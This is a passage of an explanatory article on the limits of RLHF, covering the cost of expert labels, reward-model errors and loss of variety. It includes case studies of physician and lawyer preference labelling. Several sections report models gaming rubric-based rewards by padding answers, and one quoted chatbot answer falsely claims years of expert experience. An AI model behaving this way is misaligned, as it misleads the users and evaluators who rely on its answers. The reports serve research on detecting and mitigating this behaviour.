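# The limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback: expert labelling costs, reward-model errors and loss of variety

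## How RLHF works and where its three limits arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. By 2023 RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's weaknesses.

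Researchers turned to human judgements because some goals are hard to write down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that turns behaviour into a number, and the system learns by trial and error to make that number large. This works for chess, where the rule is to win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a household robot as an example where the right rule is unclear, and advice in plain English is surely another. Two research groups independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011. The name RLHF appeared about a decade later, after Christiano and colleagues popularised the present form of the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. Comparisons are also easier to supply than examples. A person who could not write a good sonnet can often say which of two is better,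 so the model could surpass the people who teach it.

### From a prompt to a comparison

The prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" is a convenient example to follow through the whole process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT project, gives it as an illustration of what customers typed.

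RLHF starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. It may respond to the prompt with five ideas, or it may add another request of the same kind, because a page of writing exercises on the internet could easily continue that way. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly teaches the model to answer requests instead of extending them. People write good answers to a few thousand prompts, and the model is trained to imitate them. But imitation doesn't teach the model which of two acceptable answers is better.

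For that, the developers draw two answers from the fine-tuned model. Suppose answer A names five specific things to do, such as asking to shadow a colleague in another department, and answer B offers five warm but general remarks about purpose and growth. Ten annotators compare them. Six prefer A and four prefer B. (A real project would more likely ask one person about each pair, and the split would show up only across many similar pairs.)

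### The reward model

The reward model turns such records into scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that puts out one number for a prompt and an answer. To connect scores with choices, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

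Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's score increases relative to B's. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For the ten annotators above, that happens when the predicted probability is 0.6, so r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A 90/10 split would give ln 9, or about 2.2.

Only the difference between two answers' scores has meaning. Scores of 5.41 and 5 fit the data as well as 0.41 and 0, so developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by annotators averaged zero.

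The formula also doesn't show whether people disagree. A gap of 0.41 could come from ten people who all find the choice nearly a toss-up, or from six who love specific advice and four who hate it. Nor does it record how strongly people prefer an answer. Casper and colleagues construct a case in which one kind of answer is always worth 1 to the judge. The other is worth 10, but the judge sees that value only 40% of the time and otherwise sees none. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons and so gets the higher score, although the judge sees an average value of 4 in the second.

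Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if someone's preferences satisfy a few axioms, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, one utility function can represent them. This theorem underlies the use of a single number in RLHF, but the fitting procedure returns a number even when preferences don't meet the conditions. The slides of *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies a textbook on RLHF, list the ways real annotators break them: their preferences drift while they work, depend on how the question is worded, are sometimes circular, and mix several qualities that the score then combines.

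### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human looks at these answers. The algorithm has usually been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps.

Left to pursue the score alone, a policy often ends up producing nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper and colleagues report of early experiments. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. The quantity to maximise is

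expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

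This problem has an exact solution. Writing π for the policy's probabilities, π_ref for the reference model's and r for the reward, the best policy is

π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

where the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. The objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of r − β·log(π/π_ref), and this rearranges into −β times the KL divergence between π and π*, plus a term that does not involve π. Since a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, nothing beats π* itself. In words, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's habits and reweights each answer according to its reward.

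The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones). A high β keeps the policy close to where it began, because only large differences in reward outweigh the penalty, while a low β lets small differences in reward override the reference model's probabilities.

The career prompt shows how strongly β affects the policy. Suppose, for simplicity, that A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model gives each half the time. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.41), or about 1.5, so it gives A 60% of the time, the same as the share of annotators who prefer A. This policy is about 0.02 nats from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the same reward gap multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The policy is then about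 0.6 nats from the reference model and gives A 98% of the time, even though four in ten annotators still prefer B.

Real training only approximates this optimum, because a language model has far too many possible answers to list and normalise.

### InstructGPT as the template

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in 2022, combined these stages to train models to follow general instructions, and later projects copied or departed from its method. Ouyang and colleagues hired only about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, chose them by a screening test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The project used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels.

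To get more data from each sitting, the team had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt instead of comparing just two. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These were worth less than their number suggests because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so the team processed each prompt's pairs as one unit.

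Annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

Agreement among the people was more modest: two of the contractors who supplied training data made the same choice 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high, and it was by the standards of the field, since Casper and colleagues collect rates of 63% to 77% from three projects, including InstructGPT. On the career prompt, with its 60/40 split, two annotators drawn at random would agree only 52% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, about the rate at which two contractors agreed, and the choices of annotators they had never seen with 69.6% accuracy.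 That small drop is good evidence that the scores did not just reflect individual quirks, but weaker evidence about the public at large, because the unseen annotators came from the same hired team. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's labellers and researchers.

### What has joined human comparisons since

Developers have since added shortcuts to the 2022 recipe and replaced some of its parts. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward of an answer as β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels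 because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the policy can learn from each comparison without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the formula keeps the reference model, and therefore the penalty for moving away from it. DPO is thus another way to optimise the same objective, and it depends on the same human choices.

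Other changes concern where the judgement comes from. With AI feedback, a language model (the AI judge) makes the comparison, often using written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known version. A rubric breaks the judgement into explicit criteria, and a person or an AI judge checks each one. For the career prompt, the criteria might be that the answer contains five ideas, that the reader could start on each within a month, and that none assumes the reader can afford to resign. Verifiable rewards replace judgement with an automatic check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem or a software test. They work only where such a check exists, and there is none for enthusiasm about one's career.

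Cost explains much of the shift from human to AI labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of one preference label at $1 to more than $10 from a person and less than one cent from an AI judge. At those rates, labelling one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model set would cost from $33,000 to more than $330,000 with people, and less than $330 with an AI judge.

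Current post-training combines all of these methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty update to ChatGPT, describes the company's usual process as fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. Lambert's book includes the recipe for Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly on problems with checkable answers and added reward models for general preferences near the end. Human comparisons are therefore only one of several possible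 causes of an irritating habit in a finished chatbot, and attributing the habit to them requires evidence about the particular training run.

### Where the three limits arise

In 2023, Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF by the stage at which they occur: the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also marked each problem as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could deal with it, or fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF. They call this distinction soft. Their classification is still useful, though it predates most of the changes just described.

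The cost limit arises when people compare the model's responses. The survey classes the trade-off between the price and quality of feedback as fundamental, since budgets are finite and careful judgements take longer. The trade-off is especially sharp for long conversations, because an annotator could read many short exchanges in the time it takes to read one long one. Nearly anyone can judge career advice, but judging an answer about drug interactions requires someone with medical training, who costs far more per hour. Even unlimited time does not guarantee a good label. In one experiment the survey cites, people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having no deadline. Calling the cost problem fundamental to RLHF seems a little unfair, however, since any method that relies on expert judgement has to pay for it. AI judges and rubrics reduce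 the number of human labels, but people still have to write the rubrics and check the judges' accuracy.

Errors arise in the reward model because it learns what annotators approve of from a limited sample, then has to score answers unlike any in that sample. The survey also classes this problem as fundamental, under the name of reward hacking. When a policy is optimised heavily against such a score, the reward keeps rising after real quality has peaked and begun to fall, which is called over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old, but the reward doesn't fully match what people wanted. Lambert regards the problem as unavoidable as long as the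 reward is itself a learned model. A KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves from the original model but cannot correct the score.

The loss of variety arises in the policy, where a low β can turn a mild majority preference into a near-certain answer. The survey labels this problem "tractable" and does not treat all narrowing as a loss. If a model is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes, saying "probably" every time is better than saying yes nine times in ten and no the tenth. But when a user asks for a short story or a list of ideas, a second, different answer has value of its own.

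The three limits also make one another worse. A developer who can afford few comparisons gets a reward model that is reliable over a smaller range of answers, and training soon moves the policy outside that range. The standard remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers, which costs more money. It also works less well if the answers have become alike, because annotators cannot choose a kind of answer that the policy no longer produces. Casper and colleagues point out that features the reward model overrates become steadily more common in the answers sent for labelling, while those it underrates disappear.

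## Physicians: what expert medical preferences cost and how far they can be stretched

Medical answers are a hard case for RLHF because the people asking usually can't tell whether an answer is right. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced users' judgements of medical answers with physicians', then tried to extend the physicians' work to many more questions. The project, from the Chinese company Ant Group and two universities, reports both how often the physicians agreed and how many hours they worked.

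The team started with 103,575 queries from public collections such as Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Each query came with competing answers and a preference label, usually from an ordinary user. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, picked out the 7,034 queries that required clinical knowledge. Three physicians then compared each pair of answers, and their majority choice replaced the original label.

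### How often physicians agree

All three physicians made the same choice on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest. On average, two physicians agreed about 70% of the time (0.552 + 0.448/3), since one of the three possible pairs still agrees when the vote is split. The contractors on the InstructGPT project agreed 72.6% of the time. The two groups judged different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but medical training did not produce a consensus about which answer was better.

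Raw agreement makes any panel look good, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Lyu and colleagues report kappas of 0.42 to 0.51 for pairs of physicians and 0.47 for all three, which they call moderate. The overall figure is slightly odd because, with two possible choices, chance agreement among the three is at least about 0.5, so an observed agreement rate of 0.70 gives a kappa of at most 0.40. A third option, such as a tie, could lower chance agreement to 0.44 and so explain the 0.47.

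The physicians matched the original users' labels on only 60% to 64% of the questions. This is a raw match rate, so it is comparable to the 70%, not the kappa. A user's vote helps predict a physician's choice, but less well than another physician's vote does.

A simple model helps in reading these numbers. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each physician independently picks it with probability 0.82. Then

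P(all three agree) = 0.82³ + 0.18³ ≈ 0.56

P(majority is right) = 0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The first result is close to the 55.2% that Lyu and colleagues observed. On this model, three opinions cut the error rate from 18% to about 9%, which still leaves some 600 wrong labels among the 7,034, nearly all of them on the split questions. A unanimous verdict is right 99% of the time, but the winning side of a two-to-one split is right only 82% of the time, the same as one physician alone. Recording only the majority choice loses this difference. If the third physician judged only the pairs on which the first two disagree, the majority labels would be the same, and each question would need about 2.3 opinions on average instead of 3.

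Replacing each physician with a vote of five lay users would probably give less accurate labels than the same arithmetic implies. A user who matches physicians 62% of the time would be right about 69% of the time, and a majority of five such users would be right 82% of the time, but only if they made their errors independently. If a wrong dose looks plausible to one person without medical training, it probably looks plausible to the other four, and voting will not remove the error. The match rate does not measure how many lay errors are shared in this way, because the comparison used only the existing label for each pair, but it would be surprising if there were few in medicine.

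*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that could easily mislead many people in the same way. A husband asked about his wife's prenatal blood test after they had lost an earlier pregnancy. One chatbot answer interpreted the risk figures correctly and comforted him warmly, but claimed more than 15 years' experience of reviewing such reports. Geng and colleagues suspect that ordinary annotators would often prefer it, because people tend to reward a confident, authoritative tone.

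The assumption that one answer is always better may be wrong. Suppose instead that 40% of the questions have an obvious winner, and that physicians choose at random on the other 60% because neither answer is better. Unanimity would again be 55%, so the agreement rates fit both accounts equally well. But in this case the majority label is arbitrary on most questions, and hiring more physicians would not change that.

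Physicians agree much more when the question is narrower. In ProMedical, a project of the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, physicians checked answers against explicit criteria and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. This is a different task from choosing the better answer, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.47 exaggerates the benefit of narrowing the question. Some of the disagreement has moved to the earlier stage of choosing the criteria.

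### What the labels cost

ClinAlign used 632.2 hours of work from 111 physicians at $24 an hour, a total of $15,172.80. Each example took 5.4 minutes of physician time and cost $2.16. That cost is near the bottom of the range of $1 to more than $10 that Lambert gives for a single human preference label, which is surprisingly cheap given that each example includes three medical opinions.

Besides comparing answers, the physicians revised a rubric for each question. GPT-5.1 drafted the rubric, one physician proposed corrections, and a second checked the result. The two repeated this until both accepted it, which took 1.34 rounds on average. Each question therefore needed three comparisons and about 2.7 reviews. If the 632.2 hours cover everything, each comparison or review took an average of 57 seconds. Reading two 250-word answers at an ordinary pace takes about two minutes, not including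 time to judge whether the advice is safe.

The hours may cover only the rubric reviews, since the figure comes at the end of the paper's account of the reviewers. Each review would then have taken two minutes, which is still quick for a list of up to 20 criteria, and the total would exclude 21,102 comparisons. Either way, $2.16 is better treated as a minimum than as the price of a careful expert label.

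ProMedical's physicians worked more slowly, spending about 30 minutes on each instance of one question, two answers and a detailed rubric. They received $4 per instance, or roughly $8 an hour. Geng and colleagues describe this as well above the market rate for text annotation, but it is a third of what ClinAlign paid, and all ten of ProMedical's physicians had at least five years of clinical practice. Even at $4 each, having physicians label the 51,990 questions in the training corpus would have cost about $208,000 and taken 26,000 hours. The team instead had AI models write and apply most of the training rubrics, with medical professionals correcting samples, and kept exhaustive physician review for a test set of 795 cases.

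American rates are much higher. In October 2026 recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The average at Mercor, a platform that places specialists with AI developers, was $110 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). The same article mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour of data work as another contractor did in a week.

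AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compiles listings from AI training platforms' public job boards. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents on December 4, 2026, the median advertised rate ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform. The lowest median happens to equal ClinAlign's rate. These are offers rather than wages paid, and they cover lawyers and bankers as well as physicians, so they give only a rough idea of what the same work would cost in the United States.

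| Hourly rate | 7,034 examples at 5.4 minutes each | 7,034 examples at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| $24 (ClinAlign) | $15,173 ($2.16 each) | $84,408 ($12 each) |
| $110 (Mercor average) | $69,542 ($9.89 each) | $386,870 ($55 each) |
| $300 (highest platform median) | $189,660 ($26.96 each) | $1,055,100 ($150 each) |

The time spent per example affects the total cost about as much as the wage does. The right-hand column assumes one physician per example, so getting three independent opinions would triple the figures. A large AI company could afford any of these sums for one dataset, but 7,034 examples cover only a small part of medicine, and the company would want similar data for law, engineering and every other profession its customers work in.

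### From corrected rubrics to 119 principles

To reduce the cost, ClinAlign had physicians edit rubrics instead of writing them. GPT-5.1 was given the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 checkable criteria that might explain the choice. The physicians accepted 75.3% of the rubrics after one round of correction and checking. This high rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the checking was hasty, and the time per review makes hasty checking hard to dismiss.

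In one example from ProMedical, a user asked the chatbot to answer "if you are a doctor". The AI-drafted rubric penalised an otherwise good answer for breaking the requested role by admitting that it came from an AI. The physician reviewing the rubric objected that the disclaimer was a safety requirement. The corrected rubric asks for a professional tone and treats the disclaimer as correct.

Many corrections recur from one question to the next, so they can be reused. Lyu and colleagues condensed HealthRubrics, their physician-checked dataset, into 119 general rules called HealthPrinciples. They first sorted the rubrics by the urgency of the question, whether key information was missing, whether the user was a professional, and which of 21 types of task was involved, such as interpreting a test result. Within each category, software grouped similar criteria and GPT-5.1 summarised each group.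 This process was repeated until a short list remained for physicians to edit. Under one principle, when only an examination or a test could settle the matter, the answer should state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a concrete, low-risk way to find out more.

GPT-5.1 classifies each new question, looks up the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric, without needing a physician. Lyu and colleagues produced rubrics for 16,872 further questions this way, 2.4 times the number that physicians had labelled. The reported wage bill comes to 63 cents per question across all 23,906 questions, before counting any extra time the physicians spent on the principles.

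Replacing physicians with AI judges would be cheaper still, but the evidence on AI judges' medical preferences is discouraging. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 32 models with those of three general practitioners on 1,026 cases involving medical images. Even the best commercial models of the time did only moderately well, and some models built for medicine barely beat chance.

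The main test of ClinAlign was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and an AI judge uses it to score a model's answer. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset. Lyu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with another AI judge scoring its answers against each kind of rubric in turn. The last column below comes from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark.

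| Training of the 4B model | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics (LLMEval-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| AI-drafted rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Physician-corrected rubrics | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

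A larger version with 30 billion parameters improved its HealthBench-Hard score from 15.0 to 33.4 after the most extensive training, slightly above OpenAI's o3 (31.6) and slightly below the specialised medical model Baichuan-M2 (34.7).

The physicians' corrections account for little of the small model's gain on HealthBench-Hard, which was 17.7 points with the corrected rubrics and 16.0 with the uncorrected drafts. The corrections mattered more on HealthBench as a whole, where they added 4.1 of the 10.4 points gained. Lyu and colleagues say that physician supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the uncorrected rubrics did better than the corrected ones on the safety and ethics questions.

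The AI drafts already depended on the physicians, because GPT-5.1 was given the majority's chosen answer when it wrote each rubric, so the results don't show that the physicians were unnecessary. Measuring what their preferences added would require drafting a second set of rubrics from the users' labels and training on those. There is stronger evidence that principles did about as well as individually corrected rubrics on the same questions, which suggests that most of what the physicians contributed was general enough to reuse.

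### Whether better scores mean better answers

ClinAlign trained models on rubrics, and its headline results come from a benchmark that also uses rubrics. Higher scores could therefore reflect better medical advice, or just skill at writing answers that satisfy a checklist. Lyu and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation. On Arena-Hard-v2, a set of mostly non-medical prompts, the small model's score on the hard questions rose from 15.0 to 41.2. But an AI judge also scores that benchmark, and the model's medical reasoning score rose by only 5.5 points.

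In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI directly tested whether rubric scores can diverge from quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts with rubrics, once using rewards from a weak AI judge and once using rewards from a strong one. A panel of three leading models then graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel agreed with medical experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

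With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues examined each criterion that the weak judge had newly begun to credit. The three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. The judge's most common error was to accept an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The model also got worse on HealthBench, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

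The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, mostly prevented this. The share of unjustified credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score rose and stayed up. But when the panel members compared answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts if they had the rubric and the original model on 78.4% if they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers were 2.8 times as long as before training.

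This is probably because rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics went to criteria of this type, such as mentioning a symptom or adding a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but not every way an answer could be wrong or padded. The imbalance is smaller in HealthBench, at 76.1% against 22.5%.

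ClinAlign instructed GPT-5.1 to produce criteria "written in positive, additive form", so its rubrics very probably lean the same way. In Scale AI's run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose, but judges without a rubric rated the answers as worse than before. A higher HealthBench score is therefore not enough to show that ClinAlign's model gives better advice.

The comparison has limits. The rubric-free judges were models, not physicians, and were told to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which comes close to describing what the training had produced. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training configuration only once, and their rubrics came from an automated collection without ClinAlign's physician review. Lyu and colleagues stopped training when performance levelled off, typically within 20 steps, which gave their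 model less opportunity to exploit the judge. A blind comparison by physicians without a rubric would be the most convincing test of ClinAlign's gains.

ProMedical ran into a related problem and changed the formula for the reward. When safety violations merely cost points, the model learned to write very long answers that earned enough elsewhere to make up for them. Geng and colleagues therefore used

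reward = clip(S₁ + αS₂, 0, 1 + β) − λS₃, with λ ≥ 1 + β

Here S₁ is the weighted share of essential criteria that the answer meets, S₂ counts bonus qualities such as empathy, and S₃ counts safety violations. The clip keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β. Each violation subtracts at least 1 + β, so an unsafe answer cannot score above 0, the lowest score a safe answer can get. This closes the loophole only when the judge detects the violation, and ProMedical's own reward model detected 86.8% of the violations in its test set.

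Other researchers have focused on detecting the problem or making it harder to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in an AI judge to observe when a model began to take advantage of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the model has no fixed checklist to learn. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training.

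Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheap warning signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely the model is to write those same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak judge, it stopped rising midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward gave no useful signal to stop.

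The signal cannot be used to detect what a rubric leaves out. To address this, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving errors more weight and adding criteria for specific faults, but they have not yet tested either change. Someone would have to anticipate those faults, which in medicine means paying for more of the physicians' time.

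## Lawyers: pairwise comparisons, rubrics and AI judges

An expert comparing two answers can mark one down for a fault that no checklist mentions. Law is a good field for testing how much this matters, because a lawyer can often recognise a weak memo without being able to list in advance what would make it weak. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers use both rubrics and pairwise comparisons on the same 30 tasks. The team, from Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey, collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences from 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience.

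### Building answers of known quality

A fair test of the two methods needs answers that have already been ranked by quality without using either. Case outcomes are an unreliable way to rank legal briefs, because they also depend on the facts, the law and the judge. Lawyers who read two opposing briefs and correctly predicted which side won might only be recognising the stronger case, not the better brief.

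Yang and colleagues therefore created the differences in quality themselves. They took their tasks from BigLaw Bench, a collection that Harvey compiled in 2024 with lawyers who had worked at large firms. One task is to write counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and another is to write a version of an indemnification clause that favours the client. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered every task at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level so that a single unrepresentative answer could not decide the result.

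The team deliberately kept the differences subtle, and a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience who reviewed the method found them realistic for the work of junior lawyers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one only 69% of the time.

For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each of the three levels and either scored them with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task.

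### What the lawyers recovered

Yang and colleagues measured success in two ways. The first pools all the judgements on a task into a single order. For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the preferences into a strength for each level, and for rubrics the strength is the average score. Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well this order matches the intended one. With three levels and no ties, it is

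ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 4

where each d is the gap between a level's intended rank and its rank in the lawyers' order. A perfect match gives 1, swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. Random orders average 0. Across the 30 tasks, the mean was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The pooled comparisons put excellent above intermediate on 29 tasks and the rubrics did so on 17, where coin tosses would manage about 15.

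The second measure, the win rate, is the share of individual judgements that favour the answer with the higher intended level. A tied rubric score counts as half. The win rate was 66.9% for comparisons and 54.2% for rubrics.

The second gap looks much smaller because it does not benefit from pooling the lawyers' answers. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the intended answer, a majority would choose it about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons put 82 of the 90 pairs (91%) in the intended order. The near-perfect correlation is therefore due in large part to the number of lawyers. A developer who buys one opinion per pair gets labels that match the intended order about two-thirds of the time.

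### What the judgements cost

The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes, so a task took roughly 6 minutes with comparisons and 14 with a rubric. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $48,500 in total, or about $15.80 for each of the 3,069 judgements.

Nobody paid that price, which values the time of the 11 lawyers who took part through two large firms' pro bono programmes at $1,000 an hour, and that of the 40 whom Snorkel AI recruited at $125. Given a total of 242 hours, those rates imply that the firms donated about 21 hours, or 9% of the time but 43% of the imputed value. If every hour is valued at $125, the average falls to $9.87 per judgement. A comparison of median length then costs $4.00 and a rubric score $9.85, excluding the cost of writing the rubric.

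The saving depends on the number of answers. Scoring n answers with a rubric takes n scores, but comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. At the median times, the two methods take equally long for about six answers. With more than six, a developer could skip some pairs, but the ranking would be less certain.

### How much of the result is length

Claude's better answers were also longer. An excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one, and the longer answer had the higher intended level in 99.3% of the comparisons. A program that always picked the answer with more words would have identified the higher-level answer far more often than the lawyers did.

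To find out how much length mattered, the team invited 12 of the lawyers back for another 300 comparisons. It kept the excellent answers but had Claude rewrite the weaker ones to reverse the difference in length, so that an answer that had been 100 words shorter than the excellent one became about 100 words longer. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs, but they chose it in 43.7% after the rewrite.

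Suppose that being longer raises an answer's chance of winning by L, that being shorter lowers it by L, and that the excellent answer's other merits add Q. Then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. On this model, length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points, so the effect of the other merits could be tiny. A rate of 57% is also close to the rubrics' 54.2%, though the figures cover different pairs and the rubric scores have no similar correction for length.

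Preferring the longer answer can be right, since a longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers. An intermediate answer half as long as the one it was compared with had to triple in length, and Claude may well have added useful analysis while expanding it. If so, the intended ranking no longer held, and some of the lawyers who disagreed with it were right.

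The timings make a shortcut plausible, however. The median difference in length between two answers was nearly 600 words, which takes most people more than two minutes to read, and the median comparison took less than that. (Later comparisons needed less reading, because each lawyer saw the same three answers throughout a task.)

The results by experience raise another doubt about the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the higher-level answer in 74% of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years chose it in only 56%. The senior group had just seven lawyers, but it would be odd if the most senior lawyers were the worst judges of legal work. They may want something different, such as a shorter memo, from what Claude writes when a prompt asks for excellence.

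### The case for rubrics

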